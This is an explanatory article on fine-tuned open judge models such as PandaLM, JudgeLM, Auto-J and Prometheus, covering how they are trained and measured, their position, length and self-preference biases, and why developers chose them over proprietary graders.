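# Fine-Tuned Open Judge Models for Grading Language Model Outputs

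## What is a fine-tuned judge model?

A fine-tuned judge model is a language model trained to grade the writing of other language models. It takes in an instruction and one or more responses, and it returns a score or a choice of the better response, often with written reasons. "Fine-tuned" means that the developers started with an existing general model and trained it further on examples of grading. A general model will also grade if a user asks it to, and much of the research on judges compares the two approaches. The first open fine-tuned judges, PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, came out in 2023 as replacements for GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Developers use judges to compare finished models and to supply the training signal for new ones.

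### Why grading takes a model

A program can mark a multiple-choice test against an answer key, but most requests to a chatbot have no key. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who wants an explanation of photosynthesis that a middle school student could understand. Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU from machine translation and ROUGE from summarisation, count the word sequences that a response shares with a reference answer. An explanation that likens a leaf to a kitchen may share few words with the reference and still teach the student well. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) points out that these metrics are therefore prone to false negatives, meaning that they give low scores to good responses that differ from the reference.

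People can grade such answers, but this takes time and money. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected about 3,000 votes from 58 graders, mostly graduate students, and paid them $20 for every 20 questions. As an alternative, they put the question and the answers into a prompt and asked a strong model to assess the answers, briefly explain its assessment and end with a verdict in a fixed format.

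This practice spread within months. In an early example from March 2023, LMSYS, a research group centred on UC Berkeley, announced an open chatbot in *Vicuna* (2023) and used GPT-4's verdicts to estimate that it had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The group called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". By June, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) included GPT-4's grades in a public ranking of models, next to a rating based on 42,000 human votes. Later that year, Kim, Shin and colleagues described grading by a powerful proprietary model as the de facto standard for long answers.

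GPT-4's grades showed differences that exam scores missed. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small Meta model, on 3,000 conversations with GPT-4. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3, while GPT-4's average grade for its open-ended answers rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of ten. They interpreted this as evidence that a small set of good conversations quickly teaches a model a style that GPT-4 grades highly. It doesn't establish whether people would like that style as much, and the same question applies to every judge.

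### One instruction, two responses

Two responses to the photosynthesis request serve as an example. Response 1 comes from the *Prometheus* paper. GPT-4 wrote it when asked for an answer that should earn a particular score. It is correct, but it opens with a "biochemical reaction" and goes on to chloroplasts and the formula for glucose. Response 2 is invented for this example: "A leaf is like a tiny kitchen. Water comes up from the roots, carbon dioxide comes in from the air, and sunlight is the stove. The kitchen makes sugar, which feeds the plant, and oxygen, which we breathe."

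The judge scores a single response on a fixed scale in pointwise grading and picks the better of two responses in pairwise comparison.

| | Pointwise grading | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Explain photosynthesis to a middle school student | The same |
| Responses | Response 1 alone | Response 1 as "A", response 2 as "B" |
| Rubric | "Can the model's response be understood by a non-expert in the subject?", plus a description of each score from 1 to 5 | The question alone |
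| Reference answer | An explanation that deserves a 5 | The same, or none |
| Output | A critique, then "3" | A critique that compares the two, then "B" |

The rubric is the written statement of what to grade and what each score means. Here a 1 might stand for "only a specialist could follow this" and a 5 for "clear to a reader with no background". In the notation of *Prometheus 2*, lightly adapted, with instruction *i*, response *r*, reference answer *a*, rubric *e*, critique *v* and verdict *s*, the two formats are

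- pointwise: (i, r, a, e) → (v, s), where s is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5
- pairwise: (i, r_A, r_B, a, e) → (v, s), where s is A or B

Prometheus actually gave response 1 a 3, while the "B" is only an example of what a competent judge should return. According to Prometheus's critique, the response conveys the main ideas but uses terms such as "chlorophyll" and "chloroplasts", and it needs simpler language and an analogy. GPT-4 also gave the response a 3, but both critiques contain errors. GPT-4's praises the response for analogies it doesn't contain, and Prometheus's lists "photosynthesis" as an unexplained term, although the response begins by defining it.

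With a reference answer, the judge doesn't have to solve the task itself, which matters most when the task has a right answer. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, even on problems it could solve when asked separately, because the answers in the prompt misled it. When GPT-4 first solved the questions on its own and then used its solutions as references, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

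Two responses can both earn a 3 from a pointwise judge even though a reader would easily choose between them. A pairwise judge can catch that difference, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Ranking 20 models takes 190 pairings, compared with 20 sets of pointwise scores.

Pairwise comparison also brings in position bias, a tendency to favour whichever response comes first (or second) regardless of its content. Swapping the two responses and asking again tests for this bias. Zheng and colleagues did this with pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65.0% of the time, GPT-3.5 46.2%, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, only 23.8%. Verdicts are more consistent when the responses differ more in quality. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, 98.8% of its verdicts stayed the same after the swap. The usual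 remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count a disagreement as a tie.

Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer responses even when they are no better, and it can affect pointwise scores too. To measure it, the same researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list before the original, which made each answer longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%. All three models date from early 2023, so the percentages are out of date, but both tests remain useful for any judge.

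### How developers make a judge

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, describe a typical procedure in three steps.

1. Collect data. Developers gather instructions, have various models respond to them, and obtain a verdict on each response or pair. The verdicts come from people or from a stronger model, the teacher, which in the early work was usually GPT-4.
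2. Fix a prompt template. It sets out where the instruction, responses and rubric go, and the exact form of the answer. The *Prometheus* template asks for a critique, then a marker, then a whole number from 1 to 5, so that a program can find the score.
3. Fine-tune. The model receives the filled-in template and learns to produce the verdict, with the critique if the data include one.

For a judge that writes text, the third step is ordinary next-word training. If *x* is the filled-in template and *y* the target text, training lowers the loss −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}), which is small when the model gives high probability to each successive piece of the target. Kim and colleagues computed this loss on the critique and score only; including the instruction text made the first Prometheus a poor grader. For response 1, the target would be GPT-4's critique followed by the score of 3, so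 training would also push the judge to reproduce the critique's praise for the missing analogies.

An early experiment, in an appendix to the paper by Zheng and colleagues, shows what fine-tuning can add to prompting alone. They first prompted Vicuna-13B to grade without further training. Depending on the prompt, between 22.5% and 78.8% of its outputs were unusable because they ignored the required format, and at best 16.2% of its verdicts stayed the same when the order of the two answers was swapped. They then trained it on 20,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models. Consistency rose to 65.0%, level with GPT-4, and unusable outputs fell to zero, partly because the new version chose among three labels (A, B or tie) instead of writing text. The gain in consistency is therefore better evidence that training helped. On votes without ties, the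 trained model agreed with people 85.5% of the time, close to GPT-4's 87%. With ties included, it agreed 56.8% of the time, clearly behind GPT-4.

### How to tell whether a judge is any good

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge's verdict matches the label in a test set. If people preferred response 2 and the judge returned "B", the verdict is correct. Guessing gets 50% with two options and 33% when a tie is also allowed, so accuracies from the two set-ups are not comparable.

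Agreement treats neither side as the truth. Zheng and colleagues define it as the probability that two randomly chosen graders give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. For the first turn of their test conversations, they report:

| | Ties included | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human | 66% | 85% |
| Two humans | 63% | 81% |

The right-hand column, which became the famous one, excludes ties. This removed more than a third of the GPT-4–human comparisons, presumably including many of the difficult ones. GPT-4's 85% agreement with humans, against 81% between humans, also doesn't make it a better grader than a person. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. A judge that always sided with the majority would have reached about 90% on these data, which is the more sensible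 ceiling.

Scores on a scale call for a different measure, usually the Pearson correlation. For judge scores x and human scores y it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It runs from −1 to 1, and it is high when the two sets of scores rise and fall together. They need not be equal. If people give four responses 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1 although not one score matches. Such a judge ranks responses well but is a poor guide to whether any of them deserves a 4.

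All three measures depend on whether the judge's verdicts are compared with those of people or those of its teacher model. The larger *Prometheus 2* model's scores had a correlation of 0.898 with GPT-4's on a test set that the Prometheus developers had built in the same way as their training data. On FLASK, a test set from another project, the correlation was 0.659 with GPT-4 and 0.555 with human graders. GPT-4's own correlation with those human graders was 0.679.

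High agreement with the teacher shows that the training worked, but it can come from copying the teacher's faults as well as its skill. If GPT-4 overrates long answers, a judge that does the same is marked correct on a test with GPT-4's labels. The original Prometheus even beat GPT-4 on one such test, 0.860 to 0.743, because the labels were the scores that GPT-4 had to aim for when it wrote the responses, and Prometheus had trained on 100,000 examples of the same kind. Of the four early open judges that Huang and colleagues examined, JudgeLM and Prometheus came with test labels from GPT-4, while PandaLM and Auto-J came with labels from people, so their headline figures measure different things.

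### Two uses

Judge models are used for evaluation and training. In evaluation, a judge grades the answers of several models, or several versions of one model, and the totals determine which is best. *FairJudge* (2026) still describes the same two uses, which it calls model evaluation and preference-based alignment.

Training with a judge usually means reinforcement learning, in which a model, called the policy, produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and has its weights adjusted to make high-reward outputs more likely. The reward traditionally comes from a scalar reward model, a network that outputs a single number for a response and no text. Developers usually train it on pairs of better and worse responses, with a loss based on the Bradley–Terry formula for paired comparisons. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, has reward models score two responses separately and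 treats the higher-scoring one as the model's choice. A judge that writes its verdict as text can also provide the reward, and is then called a generative reward model.

In the photosynthesis example, a reward of 3 for response 1 and 5 for response 2 would move the policy towards plain words and references to kitchens. A bias in the judge does more damage in training than in a ranking. If the judge scores padded answers too highly, the policy gets higher rewards for padding, and each further round of training makes it pad more.

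## Why train an open judge instead of calling a proprietary model?

The developers of the first open judges accepted that GPT-4 graded well and used its verdicts as training data, but they objected to depending on it. *Prometheus* (Kim and colleagues) gives three reasons: users have no control over version changes, a for-profit company ends up in charge of fair evaluation, and large evaluations cost too much. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) adds privacy, because grading through an API requires sending the data to the provider.

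### When the provider retires the judge

The best-documented of these problems is that the provider can retire the model. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, originally relied on judges that its developers had fine-tuned from Curie, an early OpenAI model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for Curie and for every model that customers had fine-tuned through the same service. After that, nobody could score a new model with the original judges. The research institute Ai2 trained open substitutes, including *truthfulqa truth judge llama2 7B*, and warned that they may fail on questions outside TruthfulQA's fixed set. Scores from the original judges are still in the literature, but a small gap between one of them and a new score may now come from the change of judge.

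A second case affects a whole leaderboard, AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares each model's answers with a baseline model's and reports how often the model wins. AlpacaEval's *Leaderboard* lists the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 as both the baseline and the judge. OpenAI scheduled that version to shut down on 26 March 2026, and a user in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* later reported that it was gone from the API. The published win rates remain, but researchers have to use a different judge to add a model or recheck an old verdict.

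How much the choice of judge matters depends on the task. *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that switching the judge from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo lowered the average grade for the same model answers by 26%, from 3.36 to 2.48, on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of two-turn questions. The paper argues that pairwise comparison is more stable, since there is no objective answer to whether a response deserves a 3 or a 4.

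*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that changing the judge had almost no effect on cybersecurity benchmark scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded nine models' stored answers, which GPT-5.4 had already graded, for 437,508 gradings in all. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and no model's score moved by more than 0.22 percentage points. Some of these tasks are true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, which leave a judge little room for opinion compared with open-ended chat.

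Providers now routinely retire proprietary models. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but its notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is dated 14 October 2026, three months before the shutdown. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after the shutdown date. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, attaches every score to a numbered version of its judge panel. Readers can then see which scores are comparable, but the numbering doesn't restore access to a retired judge.

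*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and two other judges through APIs and ran five open-weight judges on local hardware. From mid-January, other researchers will no longer be able to repeat the GPT-4.1 part through the standard API, but anyone with suitable hardware and the published prompts can rerun the five open-weight judges. Those five are general models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, used with prompting alone. A fine-tuned judge is therefore no more reproducible than a prompted one with the same access to weights.

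### Independence from the companies being graded

OpenAI sells some of the models that GPT-4 grades. Even without interference from the company, the grades could be biased if GPT-4 favors text like its own. Researchers call this bias self-preference when the judge wrote the response and family preference when a related model did.

A judge's bias toward its own model family is hard to measure because a Qwen judge that often picks Qwen's answers may be picking the better ones. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 pairwise judgments from four open-weight families and compared different judges on the same family's answers. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the other three, a lift of 7.6 points. Yi, the weakest family, got the same lift from its own judge (49.7% against 42.1%). A simpler calculation, which compares one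 judge's verdicts on its own family with its verdicts on the others, would have shown a bias of 16 points for Qwen and almost none for Yi. Across the four families, the lift averaged 6.7 points and ranged from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

Familiarity seems to explain part of this family preference. The judges gave each token of a same-family answer about twice the probability they gave to one from another family, and accounting for that difference shrank the preference by 61%. All of these judges had open weights, so using an open model doesn't by itself remove family preference.

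The evidence on self-preference is mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested three families, including Llama and Qwen, and detected no such preference in any of them. Model size may explain some of the variation. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues measured how far a judge's win rate for its own answers exceeded the rate given by the majority verdict of three strong models. The excess was 41.7 points for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points for the 14-billion version. The majority verdict matched human choices on only 74 of 100 examples.

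Judges favor their own answers even when the rubric is precise. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used criteria that a program can check and found that judges could be over 50% more likely to pass a failed answer if it was their own. On HealthBench, a medical test with more subjective criteria, the bias moved scores by up to 10 points. Hiding the models' names doesn't help much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and revealing who wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect.

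### Preference leakage

The judge can also favour a model trained on its answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the fine-tuned copies against each other.

The preference leakage score uses the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average win rate the two judges give that student. If GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%, the average is 50%, so GPT-4o's excess is 10/50, or 20%. The score is the average of this excess and Gemini's, which is calculated the same way.

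With Mistral-7B as the student and judges from the GPT and Gemini families, the score fell as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the training data. In the same-family tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the training data, and other GPT and Gemini models were the judges.

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the student's training data | Preference leakage score |
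|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage doesn't occur between every pair. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero with both student models. Where leakage did occur, it increased as the judge's answers made up more of the training data, and it was lowest on mathematical questions. The judges couldn't reliably identify their own students' writing, but a small classifier told the three students apart 82.4% of the time, which suggests that the judges' preference comes from style and format. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. They used Gemini 2.0 as a judge for this test because Google had withdrawn Gemini 1.5.

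Many open chatbots were trained on GPT-4's answers, so any leaderboard with GPT-4 as its judge may favour them. AlpacaEval warns that its own judge may have this bias.

### What a judge inherits from its teacher

An open judge would avoid these problems if it didn't inherit a proprietary model's preferences. Most early open judges were trained on GPT-4's verdicts, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether such training also passes on the teacher's biases in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the same comparisons with verdicts from different teachers. To check for bias, they used pairs in which GPT-4 had written a deliberately worse response, for example by going off topic or including errors. Random guessing would score 50%.

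| Judge | Accuracy when GPT-4's response is worse | Accuracy on human votes from MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, prompted only | 32.2% | 57.1% |
| Taught by GPT-3.5 | 26.9% | 69.5% |
| Taught by GPT-4 | 18.2% | 70.0% |
| Taught by Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 71.5% |

Training on GPT-4's verdicts made the judge better on ordinary pairs and much worse on these adversarial ones. The untrained model was already easy to mislead, so GPT-4 didn't cause all of the bias, but the gap between the two OpenAI teachers suggests that the judge learned to prefer GPT-4's writing in particular. Some of the bias comes from the critiques. When the researchers kept only examples on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had given the same verdict, the judge trained on GPT-4's critiques was still less accurate (18.0%) than the one trained on GPT-3.5's (23.0%). Their remedy, which filters out doubtful verdicts and has a second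 model rewrite the critiques around serious flaws, raised accuracy to 39.1%, still below chance.

The Qwen result is more encouraging for open judges. The judge trained with a small open-weight teacher was less biased towards GPT-4 than the GPT-4-taught judge and about as accurate on the human votes, although it scored lower on several other benchmarks.

Zhu and colleagues had looked for the same bias in JudgeLM and concluded that there was none. JudgeLM preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's in 59.0% of pairs and the reverse in 16.2%. They reviewed 500 of GPT-4's wins and found that its answer really was better in 96.4% of them. This is weak evidence against bias, because GPT-4 was much the stronger model and would win most pairs under a fair judge too. The informative pairs are those where GPT-4's answer is worse.

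An open judge trained on GPT-4's outputs is independent of OpenAI only in that the company can't change it or switch it off. Its verdicts may still favour OpenAI's models.

### Privacy and cost

Privacy is still a good reason to use an open judge. An organisation that runs a judge on its own machines doesn't have to send medical notes, customer messages or unreleased model outputs to anyone else. A general open-weight model offers the same benefit if it is run locally. An organisation loses that benefit if it calls an open-weight model through someone else's API, as the anchoring study did with DeepSeek-R1.

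Cost has changed more. In 2023, Kim and colleagues estimated that grading four model variants at four sizes on 1,000 instances with GPT-4 could cost over $2,000, or about 12.5 cents for each of 16,000 gradings. GPT-4 then cost $30 per million input tokens (word-pieces) and $60 per million output tokens, so the estimate is consistent with roughly 2,500 input and 850 output tokens per grading, or 40 million and 13.6 million in total. At the $10 and $30 that OpenAI charged for a later GPT-4 preview with vision, the same job would cost about $800. At a hypothetical $1 and $5, it would cost $108. A judge that reasons at length before its verdict costs more because it uses more output tokens.

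Running an open judge can be very cheap. The smallest JudgeLM graded 5,000 pairs in 3 minutes on eight A100 GPUs, or in 50 minutes if it also wrote reasons. But JudgeLM's training data included 100,000 GPT-4 judgments, which cost about $4,000. A team that builds its own judge this way saves money only if it uses the judge for far more than 100,000 judgments. A team that downloads a finished judge avoids this expense.

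### Degrees of openness

"Open" covers several arrangements, which allow users to do different things.

| What is public | What a user can do |
|---|---|
| Nothing except an API | Send requests until the shutdown date |
| The weights | Keep a copy, run it privately and train it further |
| The weights, grading data and training code | Also inspect the verdicts that the judge learned from, and train it again |

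Prometheus 2 belongs in the last row because Kim and colleagues released the models, code and data. They had criticised proprietary judges because the training data is undisclosed, which they thought compromised fairness and reproducibility. Part of that criticism applies to their own judge, which they built on Mistral-7B and Mixtral. The developer of those models published the weights but not the original training text, so outsiders can't check whether it included a test question. The critiques in Prometheus 2's pairwise training data also came from a GPT-4 preview that OpenAI has since shut down. Other developers can reuse those critiques but can't generate new ones with that model.

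### Once general open-weight models can grade

The case for Prometheus rested on its developers' finding in 2023 that even the largest open model they tried, with 70 billion parameters, couldn't grade well enough against a custom rubric. In the *Prometheus 2* tests a year later, the open model Mixtral, prompted but not trained to grade, matched GPT-4's scores more closely than the original 13-billion-parameter Prometheus did. Mixtral's correlation with GPT-4 was 0.566 on one set of chat questions, compared with 0.492 for Prometheus, and 0.551 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.404. Against human scores on FLASK, Prometheus kept a narrow lead, 0.449 to 0.420.

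Fine-tuning still helped. Prometheus 2, built on the same Mixtral model, reached 0.555 on the human scores. General models also often ignored the required output format, so the researchers had to keep asking until they got a readable score, which they called impractical for regular use.

Reproducibility and privacy are still good reasons to choose open weights, but they no longer favour a fine-tuned judge over a prompted general model that is also open. A judge's independence depends on whose judgments it was trained on and which models it grades. Fine-tuning saves money when a small judge can replace a much larger one over a very large number of gradings, as in reinforcement learning. Teams that need a judge for their own rubric also have fewer proprietary options than before, because OpenAI has closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers. From 6 January 2027, existing customers won't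 be able to start new training jobs.

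## How were the first open judges trained?

PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus were all trained with the typical three-step procedure and differ mainly in their data. PandaLM was first, with version 1.0 released on 30 April 2023, according to a copy of its project page on Ecosyste.ms. The papers on the other three followed in October.

| | PandaLM | JudgeLM | Auto-J | Prometheus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
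| Base model | LLaMA-7B | Vicuna 7B, 13B and 33B | Llama-2-Chat 13B | Llama-2-Chat 7B and 13B |
| Instructions | Alpaca | Four public instruction sets | Six public preference data sets | Written by GPT-4 |
| Responses | Five models of about 7B | 11 open models | Various models, taken from the same data sets | Written by GPT-4 |
| Verdicts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, with human votes as a filter on pairs | GPT-4, with the score fixed in advance |
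| Amount | 300,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 3,436 pairs and 960 single responses | 100,000 single responses |
| Output | Verdict, reason, reference answer | Two scores, then reasons | Critique, then a choice or a rating from 1 to 10 | Critique, then a score from 1 to 5 |

A language model writes from left to right, so its critique can influence its verdict only if the critique comes first.

### PandaLM

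Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *PandaLM*, wanted a judge for the fairly narrow job of comparing versions of a model trained with different settings, such as the learning rate. Many teams at the time fine-tuned small models to follow instructions, and most copied their settings from Alpaca, a Stanford model. Testing whether other settings give better answers means comparing many trained versions, which is slow and expensive with human graders.

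The training data start from Alpaca's 52,000 instructions. The researchers fine-tuned five base models (LLaMA, Bloom, Cerebras-GPT, OPT and Pythia) on the same Alpaca data and paired up their responses. For each pair, GPT-3.5 then wrote a verdict ("1", "2" or "Tie"), a brief reason, and its own reference response. In one case, the instruction is to give an example of qualitative data, and the two responses are customer feedback and a customer review. The target text is "Tie", a sentence explaining that both are correct and similar, and a new example (an interview transcript) as the reference response.

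GPT-3.5 had a position bias, so the researchers dropped every pair on which its verdict changed when they swapped the order of the responses. This is an easy way to remove noise, but it only catches inconsistent verdicts. If GPT-3.5 chose the worse response in both orders, the mistake stayed in the data.

For the test set, three annotators labelled about 2,500 pairs, and the researchers kept the 999 on which they largely agreed. The instructions were new, but the responses came from the same five models as those in the training data. PandaLM matched the human label 59.3% of the time, compared with 63.0% for GPT-3.5 and 66.5% for GPT-4. Wang and colleagues call these results comparable. A later version with 70 billion parameters, built on LLaMA 2, reached 66.9%.

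All of these figures are lower than the 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people on MT-Bench, and ties explain much of the gap. The researchers ran each judge with the two answers in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties. Their published counts add up to 330 ties for GPT-4, while the human labels contain only 105. So at least 225 of GPT-4's roughly 335 errors were ties on pairs where people chose a winner. PandaLM's total was 297 ties, so at least 192 of its roughly 407 errors were of the same kind.

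PandaLM gives its verdict before its reason, so the reason can only help indirectly, by teaching the model about grading during training. To measure that benefit, Wang and colleagues trained a version on verdicts alone, and accuracy fell to 47.3%. They concluded that the reasons and references help a lot. However, response 2 wins in 472 of the 999 test pairs, so a program that always prints "2" would be about as accurate as the verdict-only version. The training of that version may have failed.

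PandaLM did seem useful for its intended job of choosing training settings. It searched 80 combinations of settings for each of the five base models. Human graders then used 170 instructions to compare the selected version of each model with one trained on Alpaca's settings. On average, the selected version won 79.8 comparisons and lost 25.2. A judge with 59% accuracy can pick a better model because its random errors partly cancel over many comparisons. The size of the gain is less certain, since PandaLM appears to have chosen the settings using the same 170 instructions.

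### JudgeLM

Zhu and colleagues used a stronger teacher and a wider range of instructions. They sampled 105,000 instructions from four public sets, collected answers from 11 open models, and picked a random pair of answers for each instruction. GPT-4 scored both answers in each pair and explained the scores, once with a reference answer in the prompt and once without. The researchers trained on 100,000 of the instructions and kept 5,000 for testing.

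JudgeLM writes the scores for the two answers first. The answer with the higher score wins and equal scores are a tie, so a user who only needs the result can stop the model there. One example question asks how many albums a band would have made if it had released two more than the two it did. The first answer is "4", and the second breaks off after "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced". JudgeLM gives them 10 and 1, while ROUGE gives the correct answer 0 and the fragment 0.30.

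Zhu and colleagues allow only academic use of the data, because OpenAI's terms prohibit using its models' outputs to develop competing models.

#### Swap augmentation, reference support and reference drop

Zhu and colleagues identified three biases and changed the training data to reduce each of them.

To reduce position bias, the researchers use swap augmentation. If GPT-4 gave answer A an 8 and answer B a 5 with A first, they add a copy of the example with B first and the scores listed as 5 and 8. This trains the judge to ignore the order of the answers when scoring their quality. The usual remedy is to run every comparison twice, which doubles the computation each time someone uses the judge, while swap augmentation only affects training.

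The problem called knowledge bias is mostly a lack of knowledge, because a judge can't spot a false answer if it doesn't know the true one. Reference support adds a reference answer to the training prompt and pairs it with the verdict GPT-4 gave when it saw that reference. Users can also steer the judge by changing the reference, without retraining, but this means the judge depends on having a good reference.

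Format bias appears when the judge's prompt doesn't match its training. A judge trained without reference answers got worse when it received one, even though it had more information. Reference drop randomly removes the reference answer from some training examples, so that one judge learns to grade with or without one.

To test these changes, the researchers trained the 7B judge on 3,500 examples at a time. Bias towards the first answer is the share of cases in which swapping the two answers changes the verdict in favour of whichever comes first.

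| Training | References in the test? | Agreement with GPT-4 | Same verdict after swap | Bias towards first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No references | No | 75.9% | 73.5% | 19.8% |
| No references, swap augmentation | No | 76.5% | 78.9% | 15.3% |
| No references | Yes | 73.1% | 67.8% | 29.4% |
| References | Yes | 80.2% | 81.2% | 11.6% |
| References | No | 75.7% | 73.4% | 20.9% |
| Reference drop | No | 76.9% | 77.1% | 17.3% |
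| Reference drop | Yes | 80.4% | 81.2% | 11.5% |

Swap augmentation clearly improved consistency and barely changed agreement. Reference drop fixed the mismatch with no visible drawback. The benefit of references is harder to judge because GPT-4 changed its scores for most examples once it had a reference, so the tests with and without references use different labels. Part of the rise in agreement from 75.9% to 80.2% may have come from GPT-4's verdicts being easier to predict when it has a reference.

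#### The 90% figure

The JudgeLM paper's best-known result is over 90% agreement with GPT-4, which Zhu and colleagues describe as better than agreement between humans. The exact figure is 90.06%, and it comes from a 33B judge that used none of the three techniques. With the techniques, the 33B judge agreed with GPT-4 on 89.0% of pairs without references and 89.3% with references.

In fact, the full set of techniques slightly lowered agreement at every size when there was no reference, while consistency rose.

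| Judge, tested without references | Agreement, plain | Agreement, with techniques | Consistency, plain | Consistency, with techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 83.7% | 81.1% | 82.6% | 83.6% |
| 13B | 85.9% | 84.3% | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| 33B | 90.1% | 89.0% | 87.9% | 91.4% |

GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 85.8% of the time after the two answers were swapped, which may explain the lower figure. A judge that learns to ignore position will disagree with GPT-4 on some of the pairs where position decided GPT-4's verdict. If so, the judge with the lower figure is the better one. The figure may also be lower because the judge had to divide its training between two formats.

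JudgeLM's agreement with GPT-4 can't be fairly compared with the 82% agreement between humans. The human figure comes from MT-Bench, which has different questions and answers. It also measures how often two people independently reach the same opinion, whereas JudgeLM was trained on 100,000 of GPT-4's judgments. The better evidence is that the 33B judge matched human labels 75.2% of the time on PandaLM's test set, which it hadn't trained on.

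The results on size may be the most useful part of the paper for anyone who wants to build a judge, because a better base model helped more than a much larger data set. The 33B model trained on 3,500 examples reached 85.4% agreement, while the 7B model trained on 100,000 reached 83.7%. Zhu and colleagues paid about 4 cents per judgment, so 3,500 examples cost about $140.

### Auto-J

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024; not the team that studied preference leakage) used far less data in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* and paid more attention to its variety. They defined 58 scenarios, such as writing an email, explaining code or planning an event, and wrote 332 criteria for them. A plan, for example, should be clear, feasible, creative and thorough. They took real user questions and model responses from public data sets in which someone had already marked the better response. A classifier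 sorted the questions into scenarios with about 73% accuracy.

Huang and colleagues list Auto-J's annotation as human, but the original paper describes a mixture of human and GPT-4 annotation, with GPT-4 writing every critique. For pairs, GPT-4 received the criteria for the scenario, compared the two responses and wrote its reasoning and verdict. Li and colleagues then discarded any judgment whose verdict disagreed with the existing human preference.

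The 960 ratings of single responses had no such check and came from GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 wrote one critique with the criteria and another without them, then merged the two and added a rating from 1 to 10. The researchers used both critiques because the ones written with the criteria followed them too closely and missed problems they didn't cover.

The filter on pairs is stricter than PandaLM's because it removes mistakes that GPT-4 makes consistently. It also removes pairs on which reasonable people might disagree, so the training cases were probably easier than those the judge grades in use.

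In early experiments, the researchers included the criteria in Auto-J's input, but the judge mostly paraphrased them. The researchers then removed the criteria from the input but kept the critiques that GPT-4 had written using them, so that the judge had to learn which qualities matter for each kind of request. The drawback is that the template has no place for a user's own rubric. To reduce position bias, they also added a copy of every pair with the responses in reverse order, as in JudgeLM.

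The main test has 1,392 pairs with human labels, 24 from each scenario. A verdict counts as correct only if it matches the label and stays the same when the two responses are swapped, so random guessing among three options would score about 11%. Auto-J scored 54.8%, GPT-4 61.9%, ChatGPT 42.7% and PandaLM 38.9%. A version that Li and colleagues trained on the pairwise verdicts without critiques scored 55.0%. Training on critiques therefore did not improve accuracy, unlike in the PandaLM experiment.

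They also left eight scenarios out of training to test whether Auto-J could handle unfamiliar requests. Its score on those eight fell only from 56.8% to 55.7%, which is encouraging, although the held-out questions and responses came from the same kinds of sources as the training data.

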